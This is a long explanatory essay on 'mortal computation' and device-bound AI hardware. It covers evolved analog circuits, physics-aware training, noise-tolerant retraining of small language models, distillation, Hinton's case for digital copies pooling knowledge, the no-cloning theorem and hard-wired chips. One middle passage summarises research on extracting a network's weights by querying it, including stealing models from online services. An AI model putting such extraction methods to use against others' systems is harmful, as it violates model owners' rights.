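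Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range it was exposed to during the experiment. Outside that range, at 23.5 °C and 43 °C, its output for one of the tones was occasionally wrong for a moment. Some later accounts exaggerate this fragility. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, reports that the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory.

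A more recent copying test went much worse. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used a similar method on a modern FPGA to evolve a circuit that pulses at a chosen frequency. They then loaded the circuit onto three other chips of the same make and model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third pulsed at a completely different frequency, about 30 kilohertz.

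The chips differed only slightly. When Whitley and colleagues loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator onto four of them, its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 megahertz, a spread of about 6%. Such small differences were somehow enough to make the evolved circuit fail completely. But that circuit was a poor candidate for copying, because even on its original chip its frequency was sometimes off by as much as 100 hertz.

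In some materials, a saved configuration may not work even on the device it came from. *Evolution in Materio* describes a circuit evolved in liquid crystal that distinguished tones of 100 hertz and 5 kilohertz. When the researchers reloaded its configuration into the same device, the circuit failed, but it regained the ability after two or three more generations of evolution. Presumably the result also depends on the liquid crystal's physical state, which the configuration doesn't record. The owner of such a system couldn't rely on a saved file as a backup, even if the hardware survived.

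### What Hinton means by mortal computation

Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in a 2022 paper. In a passage that Kleiner quotes, he describes learned values that are "only useful for that specific hardware instance", so the computation dies with the hardware. He contrasts these with the weights of an ordinary network, which are immortal because they work on any physical copy of the hardware.

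In the abstract of his MIT lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton proposes very low-power analog computers that use the peculiarities of one piece of hardware. He says they would need a learning algorithm that can exploit these peculiarities "without having a good model of those properties". The abstract of his Cambridge lecture, in the Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), makes the same point in almost the same words.

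The lack of a good model of the chip makes the knowledge hard to copy. In the two-chip example, the training program had no information about the gains, but an engineer could measure them and convert the stored values. The network was tied to one chip only until someone did this. Nobody could do the same for Thompson's circuit, because nobody knew exactly which properties of the silicon it used.

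Kleiner points out that Hinton could mean either that a mortal computation is an ordinary one that no outside programmer fully knows, or that it goes beyond what a Turing machine does. The first, simpler reading is enough to explain the failed copies in these experiments. It also implies that computations are mortal partly because we don't know enough about them, and that better measurements could make some of them copyable. For a chip with billions of interacting cells, however, those measurements might take longer than training a new chip from scratch.

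The experiments also show more varied results than the word "mortal" suggests. Thompson's circuit lost about 7% of its score when he moved it and recovered within hours, while the circuit that Whitley and colleagues copied mostly stopped working. Even when the stored values are useless on other hardware, another machine may be able to learn from the original's outputs while the original still works.

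Engineers may accept this risk because ideal arithmetic is expensive to build. In *The hardware is the software*, Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023) argue that chip designers lose efficiency when they force a device to follow a mathematical model that doesn't suit its physics. Their example of a better approach is the silicon retina, an early neuromorphic sensor. A biological retina responds roughly to the logarithm of brightness, and a transistor can do the same, so the designers needed little extra circuitry to reproduce this behaviour.

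But a logarithmic response is a property of transistors in general, so a second chip of the same design would have it too. The example therefore supports the case for type-bound systems, not device-bound ones. Most of the possible energy savings probably come from physics that chips of the same design share, in which case designers could get those savings and still be able to copy the network.

### Training with the chip in the loop

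*Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways to train systems that compute at least partly through analog physics. The simplest is to train a digital simulation of the hardware and then load the resulting settings onto the real device. The same settings can be loaded onto any number of devices, but they work well only if the simulation resembles the devices closely enough. Simulations tend to leave out material imperfections, misaligned parts and detector noise, and accurately simulating a large device can take an enormous amount of computing.

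The alternative is to put the chip "in the loop", so that the real device processes every training example. A program could change one setting at a time and keep the changes that reduce the error, much as Thompson's program kept the better strings. But this is far too slow for a large network, because estimating the effect of every setting takes about one run per setting. A device with as many settings as Kimi K3 has parameters would need about a month to work out one training step, even if it processed a million examples a second.

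Digital networks avoid this with backpropagation, which uses calculus to work backwards from the error and find how much each weight contributed. Backpropagation requires a formula for how each setting affects the output, and nobody has an exact one for a real analog device.

Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021), in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, combine the two approaches in a method called physics-aware training. The device processes an example and the program measures the actual output y. The program then uses an approximate digital model of the device for the backward calculation. If θ stands for a setting and L for the size of the error, the update is

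θ ← θ − μ × (∂L/∂y) × (∂f/∂θ)

where μ controls the size of the step. The term ∂L/∂y comes from the measured output, and ∂f/∂θ is the digital model's estimate of how the setting affects that output.

The training program in the two-chip example measured the real error but calculated its corrections as if every gain were 1. The corrections were therefore the wrong size but had the right sign, so repeating them brought the error to zero. If one of the gains had been negative, each correction would have made the error worse. The digital model can be inaccurate, but the corrections calculated from it must point roughly in the direction that reduces the error.

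Wright and colleagues tested the method on a device that computes with laser pulses. A crystal converts each near-infrared pulse into ultraviolet light, and the shape of the incoming pulse determines the colours of the outgoing light. The team passed data through this conversion five times to identify, from twelve numbers taken from a recording, which of seven vowels a person had spoken. The network had about 250 physical settings and 10 digital ones.

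With physics-aware training, the device was right 93% of the time. With settings trained only in simulation, it reached at most about 40%, although the digital model was very accurate and included noise. Random guessing would give about 14%. Small errors in the simulation build up from one layer to the next. If each of five layers amplified its signal by 10% more than the model predicted, the final signal would be 61% too strong.

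Wright and colleagues also trained an oscillating metal plate and a simple transistor circuit to recognise handwritten digits. The plate got 87% right and the circuit 93%, which shows that the method can use physics that nobody designed for computing. Their comparison was between one real device and a simulation of it, so it doesn't show how well the trained settings would work on another plate or crystal. But if the differences between a device and an accurate simulation can ruin the result, the differences between two real devices might too.

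A network trained in the loop isn't always device-bound, because settings that suit one chip will also suit a nearly identical one. But training in the loop lets a network depend on effects its developers don't know about. Training in simulation prevents this, because a simulation contains only effects that someone has described.

### Training one set of weights for many chips

Thompson already planned to prevent such dependence by testing each candidate circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. A circuit that relied on one chip's peculiarities would fail on the others and get a poor score. He wasn't certain this would work, because no experiment could cover every combination of conditions.

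Simulated noise can take the place of the extra chips. Büchel and colleagues, who work at IBM Research and ETH Zürich, used it to prepare two small language models for analog hardware: Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has more than 3 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which has about 1 billion. At each step of training, they replaced the weights with

W + γ × W_max × τ

where W_max is the largest weight, ignoring signs, in the same part of the layer, τ is a new random number from a bell curve for every weight, and γ is between 0.02 and 0.03. The model never sees the same errors twice, so it can't learn to compensate for them as chip A's network did. It has to find weights that work despite such errors.

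The team also repeatedly clipped unusually large weights, which helped even more than the noise. A chip has to fit all the weights into the range of conductances that its cells can hold. If one weight is far larger than the rest, the others end up with small conductances, which programming noise changes by a larger proportion.

Büchel and colleagues had each model write 20 billion tokens of training text, less than 1% of the amount used to create it. They then trained the noisy version on this text to imitate the original. This took 96 older Nvidia GPUs about 230 hours for Phi-3-mini and about 90 hours for the Llama model.

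To test the results, the team added random errors to the weights, modelled on measurements of a real analog chip with 64 cores. They ran each test with ten sets of errors, which is like programming the same file onto analog hardware ten times. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Original, without weight errors | Original, with weight errors | Retrained, without weight errors | Retrained, with weight errors |
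|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 70.0 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.5 | 35.7 | 43.2 | 40.9 |

Errors in the weights lower the original Phi-3-mini's score by 8.0 points, but the retrained version's by only 2.2. Even without those errors, the retrained version scores 1.6 points below the original, so its total loss is 3.8. Retraining reduces the Llama model's total loss from 9.8 points to 4.6. These comparisons slightly understate the benefit of retraining, because only the retrained models' scores include the effect of 8-bit converters at the inputs and outputs.

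The variation between copies matters as much as the average. On a test of school mathematics, noisy copies of the original Phi-3-mini scored 58.5%, give or take 8.1 points, while copies of the retrained model scored 71.4%, give or take 1.0. The retrained copies were more consistent, but still less accurate than the original digital model, which scored 79.9% without errors.

Errors in the weights can also affect a model's safety. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82% of harmful requests in one test, but its noisy copies refused 73% on average. The retrained model refused about 81% with or without the errors. Some analog copies may therefore be less safe than the digital original that a developer tested.

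The retrained models also run on ordinary digital hardware. When the team rounded the models' weights to 4 bits, Phi-3-mini scored 66.6%, almost the same as with the analog errors. Retraining the models for analog chips therefore made them less dependent on particular hardware, because weights that tolerate one kind of error often tolerate others.

The main weakness of this evidence is that Büchel and colleagues simulated the errors instead of running the language models on analog chips. They note that researchers had validated such training methods on recent analog chips for small networks, with fewer than 50 million parameters. A real chip may also have flaws that the error model leaves out. The team did try several other kinds of simulated error, including drift and read noise, and the retrained models tolerated these better than the originals did.

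The effect of model size is also uncertain. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that similar studies used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has about a thousand times as many. Larger models might tolerate errors better, because their computation is spread over more weights, or worse, because they have more layers in which errors can build up. A loss of four points on a school-level test could also mean a larger loss on a task that takes days, where one mistake can ruin the work that follows.

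### A choice for the developer

A network can learn on one particular analog chip and become tied to it, but it doesn't have to. A developer can instead train the network digitally, teach it to tolerate errors, and program the same file onto any number of analog chips. Büchel and colleagues consider this the natural use of such chips because they find analog in-memory computing poorly suited to training. The digital file would remain the master copy, so losing a chip would destroy only one instance of the network.

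A developer who trained on the analog hardware itself would lose an important way to save time, which is to split the training across many chips. Companies train large models on thousands of accelerators at once, with many groups of chips working on different examples and combining the resulting updates. This works only if a change that helps on one chip also helps on the others. Whitley and colleagues faced the same problem on a tiny scale when they couldn't speed up their experiments by spreading them over several identical FPGAs.

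A training run that takes a month on 3,800 chips, the number Mistral used for Large 4, would take more than 300 years on one chip of the same speed. A device-bound system could still consist of many chips, each holding a different part of the network, but they would have to learn from one stream of examples. Such a machine would need to be far faster than today's accelerators to learn as much in a reasonable time. A second machine would have to be trained separately.

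Given these drawbacks, a developer would be unlikely to choose device-bound training for a first general AI if a digital method also worked. That would change if the only successful method relied on physics that nobody could simulate, but no current experiment of this kind comes close to general intelligence. Momeni and colleagues found no training method for physical networks that matched the scale and performance of backpropagation on digital computers.

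A system could also become device-bound after its initial training. Suppose a company sells robots with analog chips and installs the same error-tolerant network in all of them. If each robot keeps adjusting its weights as it works, it will correct for the flaws of its chip, as the network on chip A did, while also learning about its surroundings. After a year, its weights would combine both kinds of change and might work badly in another robot. If the chip failed, the company could install the original network on a new one, but that network would lack everything the robot had learned since it left the factory.

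## Can knowledge be moved off a device-bound chip?

Suppose the owner of that robot learns that its chip will fail within a month. The owner could read out the stored values and correct them for another chip, or estimate the chip's effective weights from its behaviour. The owner could also train a second analog chip or an ordinary digital network to imitate the old one, which researchers call distillation. All of these methods need a working chip to measure or imitate, so the owner has to act before it fails.

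| Method | Access to the old chip | Main cost | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read out the values and correct them | Every cell, plus measurements of both chips | Measuring time, which depends on how the cells interact | Effects that nobody has measured |
| Infer the effective weights | Inputs and outputs, preferably of each layer | Number of tests | Anything that a set of weights can't describe |
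| Distil into another analog chip | Outputs for many examples | A training run for every new chip | Behaviour that the examples don't cover, with new losses at each transfer |
| Distil into a digital model | Outputs for many examples | One training run, and perhaps slower or dearer operation afterwards | The same kinds of behaviour, but only once |

### Reading out the stored values

If an analog chip has circuits that can select each cell and measure its current, the owner can record every cell's conductance. Each reading is noisy, but averaging n readings reduces the random error by a factor of √n, so a hundred readings make it ten times smaller. Suppose a chip has 2.8 trillion cells, as many as Kimi K3 has parameters, and 10,000 converters that each take a million readings a second. It could read every cell a hundred times in under eight hours.

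As in the two-chip example, the owner then has to correct the list for both chips' gains, which takes one measurement per cell on each chip. If the cells also affect one another, the owner has to test pairs of cells too. A block of a million cells contains about 500 billion pairs, and testing them all at a million pairs a second would take almost six days. If each cell affects only those directly beside it, only about two million pairs need testing, which takes two seconds. An engineer therefore needs to know which interactions matter, but Hinton's kind of training is appealing because nobody has to find this out.

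In *Hinton*, a pseudonymous forum member, the gears to ascension (2023), suggests scanning the chip with the equipment engineers use to examine ordinary processors. A trained AI would then convert the scan into settings for new hardware. This is speculation, and the AI would presumably have to learn from many chips whose scans and behaviour were both known. Such a converter might be worth building for a mass-produced robot, but hardly for a one-off machine.

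Developers can make such transfers much easier if they prepare for them during training. *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (2024) looks for settings that still work when they are slightly wrong. In its usual form, sharpness-aware training chooses the settings w that minimise

max L(w + ε), over all disturbances ε no larger than ρ

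where L is the network's error and ρ a limit set by the developer. It would reject settings with an error of 0.01 that jumps to 0.5 after a small shift, and prefer settings whose error never exceeds 0.03. The paper reports that networks trained in this way transfer reliably between devices and tolerate later changes in temperature and alignment. But this is a precaution, and it can't rescue a network that already depends on its chip.

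*Cross-platform frequency-domain physical neural networks with identical models and parameters* (2026) reports that one set of parameters worked on three very different analog systems without further tuning. In all three systems, two signals multiply each other, producing new signals at the sum and difference of their frequencies. The systems can use different frequencies and convert signals with different efficiencies. However, the parameters came from training done beforehand, not from one device's experience. The result shows that analog networks can be portable, but it doesn't show how to move one that is device-bound.

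### Inferring the weights from inputs and outputs

An engineer may not need the stored values to copy a chip. If the engineer sets one input of a crossbar to 1 volt and the others to 0, the current in each output wire gives one effective weight, which already includes the cell's gain. Chip A in the earlier example outputs 1.0 for the input (1, 0) and −0.5 for (0, 1), which are the weights it has learned. A crossbar with 10,000 input wires and 10,000 output wires holds 100 million weights, and 10,000 such measurements give all of them. The engineer can then adjust the cells of chip B until the same measurements give the same results.

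This is possible only if each block calculates a weighted sum and the engineer can access both its inputs and its outputs. Someone who can access only the inputs and outputs of the whole network has a much harder task. Most research on that task is about stealing models from online services. The hardest version, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026), is functionally equivalent extraction, in which the copy must give the same raw output as the original for every possible input.

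The copy's weights don't have to be identical to the original's. Many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and its constant while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's behaviour exactly the same, so either version would serve equally well as a copy.

Anyone who finds the point where a ReLU unit switches on and measures the slopes on both sides can work out the unit's weights, apart from the scaling just described. For example, a unit that computes max(0, 2x − 1) outputs 0 until x reaches 0.5, then rises with a slope of 2. Deeper layers are harder because their inputs have already passed through earlier layers.

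*Navigating the Deep* (2025) tests a method of this kind on a handwritten-digit recognition network with eight hidden layers of 16 units each. The best previous method could not recover any hidden layer beyond the third. The new one recovers at least 93% of the effective weights in each deeper layer, if the attacker knows the preceding layers perfectly. The network has only about 14,000 weights, but extracting them took more than eleven hours and about 370 million queries, or roughly 26,000 per weight. With that many queries per weight, extracting a network of K3's size would take more than 2,000 years at a million queries a second.

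Even a few missing weights can matter. In one of the networks in *Navigating the Deep*, recovering another 0.9% of the weights raised coverage, a separate measure of success, from 71% to 80%. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) likewise warns that a recovered network may not be useful even if many of its weights are accurate. Its method relies partly on information that a service's customers wouldn't have, such as the activity of hidden units, so the paper calls the result assisted extraction.

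The owner of a chip may have that kind of information, but analog noise blurs the kinks. Better measurements also can't help if the chip relies on physical effects that no set of weights describes, as Thompson's evolved circuit seems to have done, because then there are no effective weights to find.

### Teaching a second analog chip

Distillation works without any theory of how the old chip calculates. Engineers give the same inputs to the old network, called the teacher, and the new one, called the student, and train the student to produce the teacher's outputs. They usually train it on the teacher's probabilities as well as its final answers, often after softening them with the formula

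pₖ = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where zₖ is the teacher's raw score for answer k. A higher "temperature" τ brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the teacher identifies a picture as a dog with a probability of 90%, a wolf with 9% and a car with 1%. At a temperature of 2, these become about 70%, 22% and 7%. From these numbers, the student can learn that this dog looks rather like a wolf, which it couldn't learn from the label "dog". Training then reduces

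Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ)

where qₖ is the student's own probability for answer k. The sum is zero only if the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Hinton helped to develop distillation long before he wrote about mortal computation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), he and his colleagues reported that the method works very well. A student network learned to recognise handwritten digits well even when its training examples left out one or more digits entirely. In speech recognition, a single network acquired nearly all the improvement that came from combining several networks.

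Learning from a teacher also takes fewer examples. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) found that students reached the same performance with about a third of the data they needed when learning from correct labels. In one test, sorting images into 100 categories, students with a tenth of the original training data scored 35% after learning from labels and 61% after distillation. Total computing doesn't necessarily fall, because the teacher has to process the examples too. With small language models, distillation used computing less efficiently than ordinary training in two of three comparisons.

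A device-bound teacher adds a further delay because nobody can run several copies of it to generate training text faster. At 1,000 tokens a second, a single chip would take more than seven months to write as much training text as Büchel and colleagues used. The owner with one month left would have to train the student model on much less text.

The student can also cause difficulty if it is an analog chip that learns by adjusting its own cells. In *Assessing the Performance of Analog Training for Transfer Learning*, Fagbohungbe, Lammie and colleagues (2025) explain that analog memory cells respond unevenly when a training program raises or lowers their values, and that the response varies between devices. If an upward pulse adds 0.02 and a downward pulse subtracts only 0.01, ten of each leave the value 0.1 too high. Most standard training methods therefore give poor results on such chips.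 The IBM team used an image-recognition model to test a method designed to overcome this.

Hinton mentions distillation as the way to pass knowledge from an old analog computer to a new one, but calls the process "slow and painful". The owner also has to repeat it for every new chip. If each transfer loses 2% of the remaining knowledge, about 82% is left after ten transfers.

### How closely a student resembles its teacher

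A student may become as capable as its teacher without closely resembling it. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes generalisation (how well the student handles new examples) from fidelity (how closely its predictions match the teacher's).

The researchers first tried an easy case, in which a small network that recognised handwritten digits taught another of the same design. With enough examples, the student gave the same answer as the teacher on more than 99% of test images. They then used a larger network that sorted images into 100 categories. The student again had the same design, so some setting of its weights would have matched the teacher perfectly, but agreement was far below 99%. Additional artificial images helped only a little.

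Students sometimes scored higher than their teachers in these tests, which means distillation had partly failed, since a perfect copy would make all the teacher's mistakes. Stanton and colleagues found similar gaps between student and teacher with other network designs and with a text task. They concluded that a major cause is that training doesn't find the weights that would match the teacher, even though they exist.

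Agreement can also make a student look more faithful than it is. If one network is right 95% of the time and another 75%, they must agree on at least 70% of the examples, even if neither learned from the other. To allow for this, Stanton and colleagues compared each student with a student of a different teacher.

More recent work on language models supports the same conclusion. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared the reasoning that student and teacher models wrote out for math problems and other instructions. Distillation made the students' reasoning more like their teachers' than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the resemblance remained low and correlated only weakly with the students' performance.

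Engineers might do better by copying the teacher's internal mechanisms as well as its answers. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) identifies a small part of a language model that carries out a particular computation, then trains the corresponding part of a smaller model to behave similarly. In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model learned from an 8-billion-parameter model how to keep track of the things mentioned in a text. The method requires access to the inside of both models and some understanding of which part does what. Engineers may lack that understanding of a chip that exploits unknown physics.

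How much the differences between student and teacher matter depends on why the owner wants a copy. If the student can do the same work, a company may not care whether it makes different mistakes. But a developer who tested the teacher for safety can't assume the results apply to the student. Rare knowledge may also be lost. A robot that has learned to free a jammed lift door will pass on that skill only if the training examples happen to reveal it.

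### Making one digital copy

The owner can distil the old chip into a digital network once, instead of teaching one analog chip after another. The network is an ordinary file that anyone can copy exactly, so later copies lose nothing more. It may be slower or use more energy than the chip. It may also have to be larger if the chip's physics performs useful computations that take many digital operations to imitate.

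Retraining Phi-3-mini took about 22,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $44,000 at $2 an hour. But the student model started with the original model's weights. A student that had to learn everything from the outputs of an unfamiliar chip would need far more training, and a general AI would probably be a much larger model.

The owner can also move the knowledge back to analog hardware by training the digital network to tolerate errors, as Büchel and colleagues did. *Noisy Machines* (2020) had already combined such training with distillation. A company could distil its best robot into a digital model, train that model to tolerate errors, and install it on every other robot's chip.

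This plan came up in 2023 in a discussion under Jacob Cannell's essay *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, which argues that an AI is unlikely to improve itself to overwhelming superiority within hours or days. Cannell wrote that the densest, fastest and most energy-efficient chips need analog synapses, and that a designer who uses them basically gives up the ability to transfer knowledge easily.

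A commenter replied that this was a small obstacle, far easier to overcome than creating general AI. Moving the knowledge might be much harder than copying a file, but a few hundred students and engineers could probably solve the problem within a few years. The commenter proposed adding connections between groups of layers, so that engineers could record what passes between them and distil each group separately. Engineers could also distil the whole chip into a conventional computer once and copy it to other chips from there. Or they could change the inputs slightly, measure the effect at the nearest connection, and reconstruct the weights one group at a time. This might take a huge number of tests, but the chip would run them very quickly.

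Cannell largely agreed. He thought copying would mostly be a matter of speed and expense, and that even these chips would be easier to copy than a brain. But he expected the cost of copying to rise as neuromorphic designs advanced.

The commenter seems right about chips that have the extra connections. These connections divide one deep network into several shallow ones, and copying a single crossbar of 100 million weights takes only 10,000 measurements, whereas the tiny network in *Navigating the Deep* needed hundreds of millions of queries. Without the connections, the owner probably has to use distillation and accept an imperfect copy. The forecast of a few years is a guess, because nobody has tried to copy a large device-bound network.

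Designers also have a good reason to include the connections needed to read the synapses. Another participant in the discussion thought analog synapses would be a poor design if nobody could connect them to a converter and read them. This participant argued that learning works best when many copies try the same behaviour and combine what they find, which requires precise copying. Someone could still build an unreadable chip, but only if the energy or space it saved were worth more than the ability to copy it.

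### Why digital copies can pool their learning

Hinton considers this ability to combine experience a decisive advantage of digital AI. Suppose N copies of a network have the same weights w, and each studies different examples. Copy i calculates a change Δwᵢ that would improve its answers. All the copies then make the same update:

w ← w + (1/N) Σᵢ Δwᵢ

Every copy benefits from examples that only one copy has seen. Hinton argues that this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

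Separate brains can't share knowledge by averaging their connections, because the connections don't correspond. For example, two small networks might both learn to recognise cats and dogs, but in one the first unit responds to cats and the second to dogs, while in the other the order is reversed. If (1, 0) stands for a cat detector and (0, 1) for a dog detector, averaging the networks unit by unit turns both units into (0.5, 0.5), and neither can distinguish the animals. People therefore have to teach one another through words and examples. Device-bound chips would have the same problem if each had learned to use different quirks of its hardware.

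In an interview published as Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton said that a sentence conveys about 100 bits, while networks with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits when they average their weight changes. At 16 bits per weight, a complete set of changes takes up 16 trillion bits, which a connection carrying 100 gigabits a second can send in 160 seconds. Conveying that many bits in speech would take 160 billion sentences, or about 25,000 years of talking nonstop at one sentence every five seconds.

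### Stored bits and knowledge

These figures compare how fast machines and people can transmit data, not how fast they can share knowledge. A network with random weights takes up as many bits as a trained one of the same size but contains no knowledge. Trained weights also have more digits than necessary, as the 4-bit version of Mistral's Large 4 suggests.

The gap is even larger for a change in the weights. Suppose a copy of a trillion-weight network is trained on one article of 1,000 words, which takes up about 48,000 bits as plain text. The resulting change may fill 16 trillion bits. But anyone with the original weights, the training program and the article can calculate the same change, provided the arithmetic is repeatable. The change therefore can't contain more than about 48,000 bits of new information. Sending it to the other copies mainly saves the work of training each of them on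 the article.

Averaging a thousand changes also doesn't give each copy a thousand times as much knowledge if the copies have studied similar things. If every robot in a fleet learns that wet floors are slippery, the average contains that discovery only once.

A figure of 100 bits per sentence also understates what a listener can learn. "The bridge has collapsed" is a short message, but a driver who knows the area can work out from it which roads will be busy and which deliveries will be late. But language is a poor way to pass on skills that people can't put into words. A commenter on Cannell's essay pointed out that when a great scientist or artist dies, much of their intuition and skill dies with them.

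Analog machines could also teach one another faster than people can through speech. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens assigns a probability to each one at every step. At 16 bits per probability, that is 1.6 million bits per step, or 32 million for a sentence of 20 tokens. Many of these bits are redundant too, but a student network can learn far more from them than from the sentence alone.

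Hinton's argument therefore holds, but in a weaker form. Identical digital copies can divide up a huge amount of study and share what they learn within minutes, including skills that nobody could explain. Device-bound machines would have to spend time and energy on teaching, and would lose some of the knowledge each time. But the two kinds of machine probably differ much less in how much they could learn than in how many bits they could send.

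### Living brains

The brain is the most familiar device-bound system, and none of these methods can yet copy one. No instrument can measure the strengths of all the synapses in a living human brain. At a million synapses a second, measuring the 2 × 10¹⁴ that Cannell estimates would take more than six years, and the brain would keep changing in the meantime. Researchers can map the wiring of preserved tissue in great detail, but a wiring diagram doesn't fully specify how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. Researchers also can't set the inputs of each group of neurons at will, as an engineer can with a crossbar.

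Distillation works on people in a limited sense. Cannell describes training AI on human writing as distilling human minds, and language models have learned a great deal this way. But they learn from millions of people at once. Someone who speaks 15,000 words a day for 80 years produces roughly 600 million tokens, about 3% of the text that Büchel and colleagues used to retrain one small model. A recording of those words would also lack most of what the person saw, felt and thought, and the probabilities of the other words they might have said.

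The post by the gears to ascension reports that Hinton rejected the idea of uploading a brain to a computer in his talk on mortal computation. The poster understands him to mean that an exact copy of a brain's structure would behave differently, because the brain has learned to make use of its own errors. The poster thinks engineers might still succeed by first copying the structure as well as they can and then training the copy to imitate the original, which should work better than distillation alone.

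This seems reasonable in principle, since a rough copy would give the student a useful starting point, much as the original weights did for Phi-3-mini. The gears to ascension also imagines replacing a brain gradually, with the artificial parts learning from the living ones while both are connected. Nobody knows how to do either. For now, the only knowledge that survives a person is what they taught, wrote down or showed to someone.

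### Unknown quantum states

Brains are hard to copy because nobody has good enough instruments or methods. Better instruments wouldn't help with copying an unknown quantum state because, by the no-cloning theorem, no single physical process can copy every possible state.

The proof takes only a few lines. Write the two basic states of a qubit as |0⟩ and |1⟩, and suppose a machine can copy any qubit onto a blank one. It must turn |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum processes are linear, which means that a process acts on a combination of states by acting on each part separately. If the machine receives the combination (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, it must therefore produce

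(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

But two separate copies of the original qubit would be

(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2

These are different states. If someone measures both qubits, the results always match in the first state but differ half the time in the second. So the machine fails to copy the combination, and no such machine can exist.

Measuring the qubit first doesn't get round this. The measurement gives only a 0 or a 1 and destroys the combination, so it doesn't reveal what the combination was. Quantum teleportation can transfer an unknown state to another device, but the original device loses it. If an AI's knowledge consisted of unknown quantum states, its owner could therefore move that knowledge to new hardware but could never back it up.

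The theorem doesn't apply to every machine that uses quantum physics. If engineers know how they prepared a state, they can repeat the steps to make as many copies as they like. If training a quantum computer produced a list of ordinary control settings, they could also copy the computer by saving the list, though they might need to correct the settings for another machine.

The no-cloning theorem doesn't prevent engineers from copying classical weights, because it allows a machine to copy states that a measurement can reliably tell apart, such as |0⟩ and |1⟩. This is why computers can copy ordinary bits. Engineers can also copy a conductance on an analog chip. It affects the movement of so many electrons that they can measure it repeatedly without noticeably changing it, and record it as precisely as the noise allows. They could never copy the exact quantum state of every atom in the chip,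 but heat changes that state constantly while the network goes on working, so what the network has learned can't depend on it.

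## What if the model is built into a chip or locked to it?

Digital hardware can also restrict where a model runs, even when its developer has an exact file of the weights. A manufacturer can build the weights into a chip's wiring, so each additional copy has to come from a factory. A developer can lock the file so it works only on approved chips.

### Weights made of wire

A chip has transistors at the bottom and a stack of metal wiring layers above them. A factory patterns each layer by projecting light onto the chip using a plate called a photomask. All chips made from the same set of masks have the same wiring. If the wiring determines the weights, a manufacturer can change the weights by replacing the masks for only a few layers.

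Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, designed such a chip for GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. Each weight takes up 4 bits, so it can have only 16 different values. An ordinary chip multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. In this design, wires bring together all the inputs that have the same weight, and the chip adds them first and multiplies the total once:

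Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ = Σᵥ v × (the sum of all xᵢ whose weight is v)

Suppose the weights are 2, 3, 2 and 3, and the inputs are 1, 4, 5 and 2. The chip calculates 2 × (1 + 5) + 3 × (4 + 2) = 30, the same result as four separate multiplications. With this method, a unit with 2,880 inputs needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. The route of each input's wire sets its weight, so the chip doesn't store the weight as a number anywhere.

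The chip therefore never has to fetch its weights from memory, whereas an accelerator has to fetch them for every token. A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 4 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so it can generate at most about 840 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is. A hard-wired chip doesn't have this limit, though its advantage, like Loihi 2's, is smaller in a busy data centre.

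The working state changes with every token, so it still needs ordinary memory. In Liu and colleagues' design, the circuits that contain the weights take up 69% of each chip's area but use only 25% of its power. Nearly half the power goes to memory and connections to it that mainly serve the working state.

### Taalas's HC1

In February 2026, the Canadian startup Taalas introduced the HC1, a chip with Meta's 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 8B hard-wired into it. Bajic, the company's founder, claims in the chip's announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, that it writes 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times the speed of the fastest rival. At that speed, it could write a 100,000-word novel in about eight seconds.

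The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), based on interviews with Taalas, reports that an HC1 card uses about 200 watts. If it uses that much while writing at full speed for one user, each token takes about 12 millijoules. Loihi 2 needed 405 millijoules per token for a model about a twentieth the size. The HC1 is fully digital and doesn't use spikes, so the large energy savings engineers hope to get from brain-like chips may not require imitating a brain.

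Taalas itself measured the speeds of both the HC1 and the Nvidia B200 it uses for comparison. Three weeks after the launch, aicentral's *Hardwired* noted that nobody had published independent tests. But Taalas let people try the chip through an online chatbot, so a large exaggeration of its speed would have been easy to notice.

The model on the chip also differs slightly from the one Meta released. To make it fit, Taalas compressed the weights to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, and Bajic concedes this lowers the quality of the answers. He also says the model is clearly not at the leading edge.

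Users can still adjust the length of text that the HC1 handles, and can modify the model with low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a grid of weights W unchanged and adds a correction, so that the layer behaves as if its weights were

W + BA

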